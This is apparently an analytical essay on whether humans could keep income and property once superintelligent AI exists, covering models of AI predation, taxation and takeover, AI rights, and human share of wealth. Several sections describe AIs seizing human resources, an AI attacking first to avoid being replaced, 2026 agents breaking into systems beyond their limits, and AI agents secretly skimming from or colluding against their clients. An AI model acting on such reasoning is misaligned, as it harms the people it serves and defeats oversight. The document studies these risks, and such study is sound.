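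Who receives the dividends also matters. If ten families get the whole $1 million, everyone else in town depends on what those families choose to buy, which might be a lot of computing power and the services of a few musicians.

### Why current job figures can't settle the question

Figures from 2026 come from a labour market in which machines still can't do many tasks, or can't do them cheaply. The surplus of workers on RentAHuman, for example, shows that many people wanted the work, not that machines had made human work worthless.

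Good employment figures wouldn't rule out a later collapse. In Korinek and Suh's models, wages rise at first both in the business-as-usual scenario and in the one where machines learn every task within 20 years. The number of American horses grew over the sixty years to 1900, and nothing in those figures suggested that it would fall by nearly nine-tenths within the next sixty.

A few terrible years for office workers would not show whether wages had collapsed for good. Wages also collapse in the bout-of-automation scenario, but they recover once investment catches up with the machines' new abilities. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek's summary of the scenarios, adds that wages may fall if automation moves too quickly, even if machines never learn to do everything.

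It would be more informative to track, for each occupation, the cost of using a machine to do what a person does in an hour, and compare it with the price of food, energy and housing. A translator may still have plenty of clients while the cost of machine translation falls towards the point where they won't pay her enough to live on.

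## Whether a stronger party trades or takes

Theories of trade assume that anyone can refuse an offer, as a translator can turn down a job when the fee seems too low, and that people keep what they have unless they agree to exchange it. But a strong enough party can also get what it wants by predation, which means taking what another holds instead of paying for it. Premise 3 of the argument from apes, that the stronger party controls the resources on which both depend, matters mainly because of this possibility.

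The threat of predation can affect a price even if nobody takes anything. Suppose a field is worth 100 to an AI system, and the owner wouldn't normally sell it for less than 60. If seizing the field would cost the AI system 30, it wouldn't pay more than 30 to buy it. An owner who knows this may accept 29, because otherwise she would lose the field and get nothing. They might sign a contract and register the sale as usual, but the price would depend on how hard the field was to seize and hardly at all on what it was worth to her.

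### An economy ruled by strength

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models an economy without property rights. Gans, an economist, borrows the idea of a "jungle", in which anyone can take everything a weaker person holds without using up any resources, and weak people can't join forces. He adds an AI that owns nothing at first and cares only about making paperclips, an example from Nick Bostrom. If the AI is stronger than every human and could always make more paperclips with more resources, the only stable outcome is that it takes everything.

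How much an AI would take depends as much on which resources it can use as on its strength. With today's methods, an AI that makes paperclips needs metal and machinery but has no use for a wheat field, so it would stop before it had taken everything. However, Gans points out that the AI could research how to make paperclips from other materials. It would keep investing in that research as long as each unit of resources it spent let it use more than one extra unit. So people couldn't rely on an AI to leave their land alone just because it had no use for the land when they built it.

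Gans also considers an AI that must spend resources to become stronger. Each increase in strength lets it rob slightly stronger people, and it will eventually rob everyone if the next person's goods are always worth more than the extra resources needed to take them. An AI that starts with nothing must get its first resources some other way, perhaps by persuading people or trading with them. A long period of honest trade would therefore be weak evidence that the AI would keep trading once it was strong enough to steal.

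But Gans thinks such an AI might choose to stay weak. He assumes that an AI can become more powerful only by building a second AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI then has the same problem as the people who built it. The second AI would be stronger and have a different goal, so it would take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's. That would leave the paperclip AI with no paperclips, so it never switches the second AI on. It can safely build AIs that only do research, because they can't take anything from it. It gets all its resources through voluntary trade, and its existence can't make humans worse off.

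The paperclip AI could tell the second AI to hand over any resources it took. Gans doubts that this would work, because the second AI could never be sure it had gained enough power, and finishing its task would mean switching itself off. It might therefore continue and keep the resources it needed.

This argument assumes the AI would be bad at controlling other AIs. A superintelligence would be far better at AI research than the humans who had failed to control it, so it might find a way to build a loyal successor. Gans says his argument fails if an AI can improve itself without changing its goal. People could also make the AI powerful themselves. A government that wanted an AI to fight its wars, for example, would build one that was good at gaining power, and that AI would never have to take the risk Gans describes.

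### Punishment and escape

Even an AI that could take everything might do better by taking less. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which humans own. The paper covers four cases, each with humans having less power over the AI than in the one before.

In the first case, humans can punish theft, such as by fining the AI or cutting off its electricity. The AI would most like to steal without being punished, but it would rather trade than steal and be punished. Suppose it gains 10 from unpunished theft and 6 from trade, but loses 4 if it is punished. If humans would lose 5 by accepting the theft and only 3 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI, they will punish it, so the AI buys the zinc instead. If they would lose 8 by punishing it, they will accept the theft, so the AI will steal.

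This means the law protects only property worth the cost of defending it. An AI could exploit this by stealing a little from each of a million people, none of whom would find it worthwhile to respond. People could discourage this by punishing even small thefts at a loss, but they would have to do so consistently enough for the AI to believe they would continue.

In the second case, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs are just as strong, and each controls its own area. People can move to another area and take some of their ability to produce zinc with them. The local AI can steal everything they have, or it can skim, taking only part of it each year so that they stay. In a single year, it gains most from stealing everything, less from skimming, and less still from stealing what is left after people have fled. It gains least from trade, so it never pays for zinc.

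Its choice depends on how patient it is. Let *S* be what it gains from stealing everything in the first year, *s* what it can steal in each later year, and *T* what it gains each year from skimming. Its patience, δ, is the value it puts on a gain next year as a fraction of the same gain now. It will skim if:

δ × (*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The left side is the loss from having less to steal next year, and the right side is the extra gain from stealing everything now. If *S* is 10, *T* is 6 and *s* is 2, the AI skims when its patience is at least 0.5.

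| Patience | Total value of stealing everything | Total value of skimming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 28 | 60 |

This protection depends on people having somewhere better to go. A rival AI might take less because it needed less zinc or was more benevolent, but rivals could also agree not to compete for people. The local AI might also stop people from leaving, as beekeepers try to prevent swarming. Some people would lose more by moving than others. A farmer, for example, would lose more than a programmer because he would have to leave his field behind.

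### A ruler that taxes

In Thompson's third case, people can't escape at all, because one AI controls everything or the AIs work together. He argues that even then, AI may leave people enough to live on. If it takes everything this year, people will have little reason to produce more zinc next year, so it may gain more from a tax they can afford to pay every year. The economist Mancur Olson similarly argued that human autocrats have an interest in their subjects' prosperity if they expect to go on taxing them.

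The condition for taxing is the same as for skimming, and Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet it easily, because an AI with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. He warns that designers who make AIs short-sighted to keep them from seeking power could make them more likely to steal everything at once. A patient AI might commit itself to a fixed tax, because people would invest more if they knew how much they could keep.

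But a long life doesn't guarantee this kind of patience. Suppose an AI can double its resources every year by investing them. A tonne of zinc today is then worth as much to it as two tonnes next year, so its patience is only 0.5. If it can double them every six months, its patience falls to 0.25, and with the figures above it will steal everything even if it expects to live forever. Thompson's argument would therefore be risky to rely on in a very fast-growing AI economy. An AI that expected a rival to replace it soon would also have little reason to wait.

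Even a patient ruler has reason to leave people only what keeps them productive. Thompson says the same is true of slavery. An AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could take from them over time, and it would have no reason to be cruel for the sake of it.

This is close to the position of the Illinois dairy cow, and a farmer's patience doesn't protect her from being replaced. Similarly, a patient AI would have no selfish reason to feed people too old to work, unless younger people worked harder because they knew they would be looked after too. So Thompson gives a good reason to expect that a ruler who needed human workers would keep some of them alive, but a much weaker reason to expect them to live well.

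### Payment in advance

In the last case, the AI has only one chance to get zinc from humans, perhaps because many other AIs want the same zinc. It has no future tax income to protect, so it will steal any large stock it finds. People know this, so they produce only enough zinc for their own use. Thompson adapts this case from a study of trade with bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

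The AI's payoffs, from highest to lowest, are:

1. *S*, from stealing a large stock of zinc
2. *E*, from trading
3. *I*, from ignoring the humans
4. *s*, from stealing the little that they produce for themselves

When people have almost nothing, a superintelligent AI gains more by ignoring them than by stealing from them, because it has better uses for the energy and attention that a theft would take.

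If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay people before they produce it. Since the zinc arrives later, the trade is worth only β × *E* to the AI now, where β is its patience over the time it has to wait. It will pay in advance if this is at least as much as it would get from ignoring them:

β ≥ *I* / *E*

If ignoring humans is worth 3 to the AI and trading with them is worth 6, the AI will pay them when its patience, β, is at least 3 / 6 = 0.5. If β is lower, it leaves the humans alone and they stay poor.

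Unlike most strikes, this one needs no organiser, because each person has reason not to produce extra zinc for the AI to steal, regardless of what others do. But the threat works only if the AI can't force people to work and the payment is hard to take back. The AI might take back gold as soon as people had delivered the zinc, but it couldn't easily take back a meal or a vaccination.

Humans also need a reason to keep their side of the bargain. In the model, people who take the payment and produce nothing lose the little they have when the AI raids them to collect the debt, so they do better by delivering. The model leaves out the effort they would save by not mining. If mining were hard enough, they might prefer to keep the payment and accept the raid, and an AI that expected this wouldn't pay them.

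### If the AI wants only the land

Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if they can't punish the AI, they can't escape from it, and it is impatient. But this holds only if the AI wants something people produce and can't get it more easily without them.

Suppose the AI can mine its own zinc, so that ignoring humans is worth 7 to it and trading with them is still worth 6. It would then pay in advance only if its patience were at least 7/6, which is impossible because it would have to value zinc next year more than zinc now. The ruler that taxes people has a similar choice. If it gets 6 a year in tax but could get 7 a year by replacing the miners with robots, it will take the mine however patient it is. It wants the mine's output and needs the miners only while they are the cheapest way to get it, just as farmers needed horses only until they could buy tractors.

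Thompson replies that humans would probably have a comparative advantage in simple work, because a superintelligence could use its computing power for harder problems. This might be true, but the savings would still have to cover transaction costs and the value of the land and energy the miners use.

The bonobo's position is worse because palm-oil companies want its land and have no use for anything it produces. Land doesn't become less productive when its inhabitants lose their reason to work. Suppose an AI could make 10 a year by clearing a forest for its own use, or 6 a year by taxing the people who live there. Clearing the forest yields more every year, so it is better at any level of patience. An AI with a patience of 0.9 would value clearing at 100 in total and the tax at 60, and a more patient AI would gain even more by removing the people.

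The other protections also work badly for land. People who escape leave behind the land the AI wanted, and they can't threaten to stop producing it. They could still make the land hard to seize, but bonobos can't even do that when a company clears their forest with chainsaws.

Thompson considers an AI that has no interest in human resources but harms people as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to make a deal if the damage were greater. But they would need to offer something the AI could use. A town about to lose its water supply might offer everything it owned, and the AI would still refuse if it had no use for any of it.

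### Why humans and AIs might attack each other

Humans can also take from AIs. Under present law, AI systems are property, and their owners can delete or reprogram them and keep everything they produce. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that this could push humans and AIs into a war that neither wants. They assume an AI about as capable as people, with somewhat different goals from its owner's. The owner would rather replace it with a more obedient system, and the AI can't achieve its goals if it is replaced. So each side has a reason to disable the other first.

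A draft of the article models this as a game with the following payoffs. For humans, attacking includes shutting down or reprogramming the AI.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving it alone. If it doesn't attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each by leaving each other alone.

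Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects humans to destroy it. They say a peace treaty wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

A law against deleting AIs might stop the AI from attacking, but it could easily fail. The AI would refrain only if humans left it more than 1,000, and humans would do this only if they kept more than 3,000 for themselves. Both conditions could be met if humans gained 5,000 from dominating the AI, but not if they gained 3,999. The AI might also expect humans to repeal the law later, because every protection for the AI would leave humans with less.

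### How contracts could keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein's solution is to give AIs some of the rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them. An AI could then, for example, design a vaccine in return for computer time. It would need property rights to keep what it earned. If it couldn't sue, humans could demand better terms by threatening to destroy it.

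In the model, each deal is worth only 3 to each side, but the two sides can keep making deals until one attacks. After 1,667 deals, each has gained 5,001, slightly more than either could have got by attacking. Unlike a ban on deletion, a contract benefits both sides, so both have a reason to keep the system going.

Salib and Goldstein ignore that later gains may be worth less, and say that including this would generally mean only that more deals were needed. But if each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, and peace never becomes the better choice. For peace to be better, the loss has to be less than 0.06% per deal. At one deal a day, that is about 20% a year, so an AI that could increase its resources by 25% a year would do better to attack. Their figures aren't meant as estimates, and larger or more frequent deals would make peace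 easier to keep, but the result still depends on patience as much as Thompson's does.

Trust would matter too. Even if peace is worth more than 5,000 to both sides, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking as well, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest giving AIs these rights early, while humans could still take everything an AI produces. Humans would lose something by giving up that advantage, so doing it would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a promise. But humans could learn little from a weak AI's good behaviour in return about what it would do later, because it couldn't yet attack successfully.

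Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had traded in the past. But neither group was vastly more capable than the other, and each still had goods and skills the other wanted.

### When humans have nothing left to sell

Salib and Goldstein concede that repeated trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Humans could sell land and minerals for a while, but once the AI had bought what it wanted, only their work could keep the trade going. If that work became worthless, the AI's best choice would again be to seize whatever they had left. The same could happen if people used scarce energy that the AI needed.

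Conflict could start well before human work became worthless. The model requires that neither side knows when the last deal will be. Suppose everyone knew that the AI would have no use for human workers after 2060. It would plan to attack then, so humans would have a reason to attack in 2059. The AI would expect this and have a reason to attack in 2058, and so on back to the present. In practice nobody would know the exact year, which makes an early attack less tempting, but steadily falling demand for human work could still make both sides nervous.

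Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could last a long time, and that war is destructive. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have a 50% chance of winning the rest. Each side would therefore get an average of 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would do better under any peaceful division that gave each more than 40%.

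By the same reasoning, humans would get much less if the AI were far stronger. If it had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, it could expect to get about 98% of them by fighting. Peace would still be better for both sides, but humans could get at most about 2%. Like the owner who sold her field for 29, they would avoid an attack by accepting a very bad deal.

Humans could get a better deal by making war more destructive. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would automatically cripple advanced chip production if an AI tried to seize power. They think this would hurt AIs much more than people, who could manage with older computers. If the system raised the damage from war from 1% to 30% of all resources, the AI could expect only about 69% from fighting, and humans could hold out for up to 31%. The macaques in Bali bargain in a similar way, since visitors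 want their glasses back unbroken. But people would have to keep the system safe from accidents, and a superintelligence might find a way to disable it before attacking.

Giving AIs rights could also make them stronger, because they could use their earnings to buy computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein propose banning AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight, with heavy penalties for violations. This might work for an AI of roughly human ability that needs its contracts and bank account, but it would not work for one strong enough to do without them. Salib and Goldstein say their argument doesn't apply to AIs that can defeat humans while losing almost nothing and that gain nothing from trade. They think only an extraordinarily powerful AI would meet those conditions, but a superintelligence might be that powerful.

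Several AIs of similar strength would also have to deal with one another, so they might want property rules even if humans had nothing to sell.

### Break-ins by AI agents in 2026

In all these models, AIs choose between taking and trading by working out which will gain them more. In 2026, some AI agents did enter other organisations' computer systems without permission, including during tests of their hacking skills. These cases show that an agent can use someone else's system to finish its task, and that the limits its developers set don't always stop it. They don't show that the agents wanted wealth or compared breaking in with buying access, so they are weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would choose predation for economic reasons. But an agent that never considers paying could be just as dangerous to an owner. Offering it a better price would not help her, so she would need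 security that it couldn't get past or a court that could punish whoever was responsible for it.

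## Whether humans could live on what they own

People whose wages had collapsed could live on what they owned only if AI systems honoured their property claims and the income covered their living costs. Somebody would also have to manage assets that the owners might not understand.

### Why AIs might want human property to be safe

In the Overcoming Bias post *Prefer Law To Values*, Robin Hanson compares choosing what kind of AI to build to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree needs the locals to respect her property, but no longer needs them to value her skills much. If AIs used the same law with humans as among themselves, he expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in whatever strange world the AIs made. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that people already prevent war and theft on a large scale mostly through commitments and monitoring,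 with little help from empathy.

Hanson's retiree is safe only if the law covers her as well as the locals. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi uses Alaska to explain why it might. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because people everywhere would wonder whether they would be next and would stop working and investing, leaving even the winners with less to buy. He expects AIs to reason the same way about humans, provided the AIs own property themselves and so have something to lose.

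Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights fails once humans have nothing left to sell, but Assadi's still holds, because the AIs he describes leave human property alone to protect their own.

His main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921, under which the state took over industry without compensation and seized crops from peasants. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an interview with Filan, he says that industrial output fell by 80%, the grain harvest by 40% and the population of Moscow and St Petersburg by almost 60%. Russia was fighting a civil war in those years, just after a world war, so these figures can't show how much of the collapse the seizures caused. AIs would also be taking from people who produced nothing, whereas the Bolsheviks took from the people who grew the food and ran the factories.

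### Drawing a line around humans

Filan objects that the AIs could agree to cut out only those who do no useful work, so a working AI would have no reason to feel threatened. Assadi replies that it would, because newer AIs will one day make it obsolete and it will then be living on its savings, like the humans. A rule that lets the strong rob those who do no useful work would then harm it too. Many AIs might be in this position, since more capable systems tend to cost more to run and an AI economy would probably use plenty of less capable ones for simple jobs.

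This reply works only while AI keeps improving and old AIs can't upgrade themselves. Assadi says that if AIs can upgrade, perhaps humans can too, for instance as digital copies of their brains. Filan doubts that upgrading humans would be as easy, because engineers can inspect and change an AI far more readily than a brain. Progress might also end. AIs that had discovered nearly all useful technology might be able to foresee who would still be useful in a thousand years, and those who expected to stay useful would have nothing to fear from robbing the rest.

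The less humans own, the less alarm among AIs it would take to protect their property. If humans own 2% of all wealth and AIs take it, the AIs' share rises from 98% to 100%. The AIs end up worse off only if the theft lowers the value of everything by more than 2%, for example because nervous AIs stop investing. If humans own half of all wealth, the AIs double their holdings by taking it, and they end up worse off only if values fall by more than 50%. So human property is most tempting while humans own a lot of it, which is probably also when AIs are least able to seize it. Later, when humans own very little, even slight alarm could protect them, but if no AI were alarmed, the AIs would still gain by taking the last 2%.

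Assadi considers three ways AIs might avoid that alarm. In one, a single AI becomes so powerful that it has no one it needs to reassure. He accepts that his argument fails in that case, but gives only a 5–10% chance to the kind of runaway self-improvement that could cause it. This is a personal estimate, based on data he calls extremely noisy.

AIs might also be so good at making agreements that they wouldn't need property rules to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi answers that even perfectly rational parties fail to agree when they can't prove what they know or bind themselves to keep a promise. Two AIs could jointly build a third to enforce their treaty, but either might hide a flaw in the third AI. He also points out that Amazon is much better at organising people than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet the man is safe from Amazon. That comparison is less helpful, since a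 government stronger than Amazon protects them both.

Finally, AIs might respect only other AIs' property. Assadi doubts that species would be the natural dividing line in a world full of firms that mix humans and AIs. Workers might line up against owners, or one group of AIs and humans against another. But people have often run stable property systems that excluded a whole class, and such a system can last for centuries if everyone with power is sure of staying outside that class. American slaveholders had secure title to their land and to the people who worked it. Under the English common law of coverture, a married woman's property came largely under her husband's control, and this didn't make men fear for their own.

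### Losing property without a theft

AIs might be able to get what humans own without breaking any rule, for instance by taxing land heavily. Suppose the land under a woman's house could earn $100,000 a year with computers on it, and the government takes 80% of what land could earn. She owes $80,000 a year, so if her income is $60,000, she has to sell, and the buyer will pay only for the $20,000 a year left after the tax. AIs would pay the same tax on their own land, so none of them would see the tax as a sign that property was no longer safe.

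A well-meaning human government might pass the same law. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains that many economists like land taxes because landlords can't move their land abroad and a tax doesn't reduce the amount of land. The woman could keep paying the tax if she also owned shares whose dividends grew as fast as the value of her land. If the dividends grew more slowly, she would eventually lose the house.

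AI firms could also use the methods companies use now, such as manipulative advertising, unfair small print and lobbying. *On Owning Galaxies* suggests that an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign away everything. This is a serious gap in the argument from fear, because an AI that talked an owner into a terrible deal would frighten other AIs only if they were as easy to fool as the owner was.

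### The Amish, the commons and the Cherokee

People who expect human property to survive sometimes cite the Amish, religious communities in North America that avoid much modern technology. Other Americans could easily outvote or overpower them but don't take their farms, so a group can fall far behind in technology and keep its land. But the Amish work and sell things their neighbours want. They are also citizens with equal rights, and an American who voted to seize their farms could imagine losing his own.

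The enclosure of common land in England is a worse precedent for humans. Parliament passed most of the enclosure acts between about 1760 and 1830. They turned land on which villagers had customary rights, such as grazing a cow or gathering firewood, into private plots, and many villagers became landless labourers. Yet farms became more productive and England led the Industrial Revolution, which suggests that taking property from one group does not always destroy confidence among other owners. The landowners who gained had no reason to fear for their own property, because Parliament was strengthening written titles and abolishing rights that rested on custom.

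Most humans would enter an AI economy with written titles to their property, so they would start in a better position than the villagers. But whoever makes the law can change which kinds of title count. Defenders of enclosure also point out that living standards later rose for every class. The villagers' descendants shared in this largely because factories needed workers, and people whose work was worth nothing couldn't count on sharing in a similar rise.

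Some colonised peoples lost more than others. Assadi notes that the British did not confiscate all property in India, where some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and that even the Mongols and the conquistadors left conquered people with something. In Tasmania, the worst case he describes, Europeans killed many of the inhabitants in a short war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. According to Assadi, the Tasmanians had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. He concludes that humans would be in most danger if they suddenly met a separate and very powerful society of AIs, and safer if AIs joined human institutions gradually.

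The Cherokee don't fit this pattern well. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up the kind of farming American officials wanted, so they were much closer to being part of the legal system than the Tasmanians were. Andrew Jackson's government sent them to Oklahoma anyway. Assadi blames racist ideology and a lack of police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. He thinks the decision was a mistake that hurt the United States, because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers. That may be right, but the harm came from the reaction of other tribes, who could see that they might be next. White Americans went on buying and selling land with confidence, including land that had belonged to the Cherokee. A group of AIs that felt as secure as those settlers could take human property without hurting its own economy much.

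### The dispute over owning galaxies

In January 2026 people argued publicly about whether humans could live on shares in AI companies. Trammell and Patel had published their essay at the end of December. Patel summed it up by predicting that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would control all the galaxies.

*On Owning Galaxies* disputes the assumption that a share bought today would entitle its owner to anything after superintelligence. It argues that property rights depend on power, and a superintelligence would have more power than any court. The Aztecs' ownership of their gold did not stop the Spanish from taking it. A chief executive who had built a superintelligence loyal to himself would be unlikely to resign because a legal document let the board dismiss him, and a disloyal superintelligence would have even less reason to obey such a document.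 Several AIs might agree to respect one another's property, but humans would have no part in that agreement, much as dogs have no part in human contracts.

The essay also argues that a benevolent AI wouldn't necessarily help shareholders. An AI that cared about everyone might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived. Investors therefore need an AI that obeys the law but doesn't try to improve it.

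Scott Alexander replied that it is quite possible humans could live on what they own. He accepts that nobody gets anything if AI is out of control. But companies train their systems to behave roughly like a good remote worker, who serves users, obeys national law and defers to a board. If this training succeeds, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards, nobody may have time to design a new economic order. The people in charge would mostly be rich and would want to keep the existing order. An executive who tried to make the AI serve him personally would need help from his own staff, who might quit or report him.

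Critics answered that a whole company might do what its chief executive couldn't do alone, and that rules written for chatbots may not hold for a system that can take over the world. Alexander was defending only one scenario among many, and the objections don't rule it out. But they suggest that today's shares would keep their meaning only in a fairly narrow range of futures, in which AI obeys human institutions and those institutions stay much as they are.

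Distance would make a claim to a galaxy harder to enforce than a claim to a flat or a pension fund on Earth. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if somebody invaded a galaxy, its neighbours might not learn of it for millions of years, so no central government could reliably punish the invader.

### How the human share of wealth changes

Even if AIs honour every human claim, other owners might grow rich faster. Let *r* be the yearly return on human wealth, *c* the fraction of it that people spend each year, and *g* the growth rate of all wealth, including what AIs own. Human wealth grows at *r* − *c*. The human share is human wealth divided by all wealth, so its growth rate is the growth rate of the first minus that of the second:

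growth of the human share = *r* − *c* − *g*

Suppose humans earn 30% a year on their wealth and spend 1% of it, while all wealth grows by 32% a year. Human wealth then grows by 29% a year, but the human share of all wealth shrinks by 3% a year and halves in about 23 years. By then, humans are about 800 times as rich as when they started, and the whole economy is about 1,600 times as rich. These figures use continuous rates. If growth compounded only once a year, halving would take about 30 years.

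| Return | Spending | Growth of all wealth | Growth of human wealth | Change in human share | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 32% | 29% | −3% | 23 years |
| 30% | 2% | 32% | 28% | −4% | 17 years |
| 28% | 1% | 32% | 27% | −5% | 14 years |
| 30% | 1% | 29% | 29% | 0 | Never |

AI wealth can grow faster than human wealth if AIs earn better returns or spend less on themselves. If AIs could own property, they could also save their wages, while most humans would have no wages to save. *Dos Capital*, a response to Trammell and Patel, points out that this is a problem for Assadi's plan. AIs with property rights have a reason to protect human property, but they are also likely to end up with nearly all the capital.

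### What a shrinking share can buy

A person's shrinking share does her little harm when she buys things that AIs can make more of. If medicine gets cheaper and she is 800 times as rich, she can buy all the medicine she wants, even if AIs are richer still. Her shrinking share is a problem when she wants goods in fixed supply, because she must outbid AIs for them.

Land is the clearest example. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of the world's income. If that share stays the same while the economy grows and the amount of land doesn't, rent per acre would grow as fast as the economy.

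Suppose a woman has $2 million and spends 1% of it, or $20,000, in the first year, including $5,000 on land and energy for her home and food. Her budget grows by 29% a year, but the price of land and energy rises by 32% a year, in line with total wealth. After about 46 years, the same land and energy cost her entire budget, even though it has grown about 660,000-fold. She could spend more than 1% of her wealth, but her wealth would then grow more slowly and fall behind sooner.

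A person could protect herself by owning the land she lives on, as long as she could afford the taxes on it. Energy may be less of a problem than land, because AIs could build more solar panels. Trammell and Patel think the share of income going to natural resources might stay small for a long time. But they presume it would rise to 100% if people and machines eventually filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. Rents would then rise even faster than the economy, which would greatly benefit landowners but do serious harm to tenants.

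### The aristocrats who missed the factories

Europe's landed aristocrats are a discouraging precedent for humans who hope to stay rich by owning things. Before the Industrial Revolution, they held most of the capital and controlled politics. They could have paid for the factories and railways themselves. But within one or two centuries they had lost most of their relative power, often without violence, because new fortunes grew much faster than theirs.

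Many of these fortunes began with a small loan and a single mine or mill. Once the business was profitable, its owner could expand without asking a duke for money. He also knew better than the duke what a factory site was worth. If a mill could make £1,000 a year on a field that would earn £50 as pasture, a landowner who understood only farming might rent it out for £60 and think he had done well. AI firms could deal with human investors in much the same way, and would know far more than them about the new assets.

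Small losses of this kind add up. Suppose existing owners start with everything and keep 99% of their share with each new generation of companies, while newcomers get the rest. The original owners' share falls to half after about 69 generations. If they instead lose half their share to newcomers each time, it falls below 1% after seven. A generation of companies might last decades now, but in a very fast-growing economy it could last only a few years.

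An index fund is the obvious defence, but it gives ordinary investors no share of companies that stay private. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. They think the trend may continue, because outsiders find it hard to judge a company whose main asset is secret technology. But AI might make such companies easier to value, or help small savers pool their money. If it does neither, an index fund would leave out many of the fastest-growing companies.

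The aristocrats' decline was mostly relative, though. A family could lose its place in government and still have a large house and plenty to eat. Humans could live very well after a similar decline if they kept enough land and energy to support themselves.

### Owners who own almost nothing

A large human share of wealth would not help people who own none of it. About 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, according to Trammell and Patel, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. Poorer households that have wealth hold much of it in their homes. An ordinary house in Kansas City is no use for making robots or computers, and most of its value comes from an ageing building and from being near other people. For the price of the median American house, a buyer could get more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

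Trammell and Patel think full automation would make these differences much larger. Until now, saving by the rich has also helped workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when investors build more hammers, returns fall and wages rise. If robots can use the hammers, this no longer happens, and nearly all income goes to owners. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is now 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest it could settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

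In practice the rich save more and get better investments, so the wealth gap could keep growing. Families could also almost never recover from a financial mistake. Today, a man who gambles away his savings can go back to work, but in this economy neither he nor his children could earn the money back.

Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons why this might not happen. A family with many children divides its fortune, for example, and voters may be less tolerant of billionaires who are immortal and unemployed. Taxes could also push the return on wealth below the growth rate of the economy, which would eventually even out differences in wealth. The tax argument applies to the rich the same wealth-share formula that could leave humans behind AIs.

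Alexander also thinks the sharpest divide might be between generations. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half of the first payment would have $25 million at the start of the second year. People born centuries later, after returns have fallen, could never catch up.

*Dos Capital* argues that such gaps don't matter much in themselves. If one man has a nice apartment and a million dollars while another has the Andromeda galaxy, the first man may have nothing to complain about. Patel disagrees, and thinks it would be hard to justify Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies even if everyone else had $10 million a year. *Dos Capital* does accept that great wealth can become political power. Fixed resources are another reason to worry, because the owner of Andromeda might also want the land under the first man's apartment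 and could easily outbid him.

### Who would check the agent

Human owners would need help managing their assets in an economy they couldn't follow. Unlike the apes, they could hire a fiduciary, an agent legally bound to act in their interest. If an ape had once owned a little gold, and an honest broker had later moved it into the stock market, the ape might be very rich by now without understanding what shares are.

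Living on investments requires an honest broker, and an owner may be unable to tell whether the broker is honest. An ape couldn't have told whether its broker was investing its gold or keeping it. Humans can read accounts, but that may not be enough when the agent is far more capable than the client. Suppose a client's agent earns 30% a year on her money and secretly keeps 2% of the total each year. Her wealth still grows by 27% a year, as in the third row of the table, so she may be pleased, but her share of the economy halves in 14 years instead of 23. In a slow economy she might notice that her savings weren't growing. In a fast-growing one, the agent could steal from her for decades without her noticing, because she would still get richer every year.

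She could expose a simple theft of this kind by comparing her agent's results with those of an index fund. The comparison would be less useful if the fund left out the best private companies, because the agent could then beat the index and still keep part of the gains.

Fraud could also happen inside a company she owns shares in. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and has 100 million shares. Its AI managers issue another 100 million shares to themselves for $20 million. The company is now worth $120 million, but each share has fallen from $1 to 60 cents. Issuing new shares is a normal way to raise money, and it wouldn't have hurt her if the managers had paid a fair price. To object, she would need to know what the company was worth, which she had hired an agent to find out.

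Another way to check an agent is to hire several. They could watch one another, and the client could reward any that proved another was cheating and dismiss any that kept quiet. This could work even with disloyal agents, as long as each gained more from reporting a theft than from joining it. But if the agents were copies of the same AI, or wanted the same things, they might all agree to cheat. A client would do better to hire agents from rival developers, though she might still not know how independent they were.

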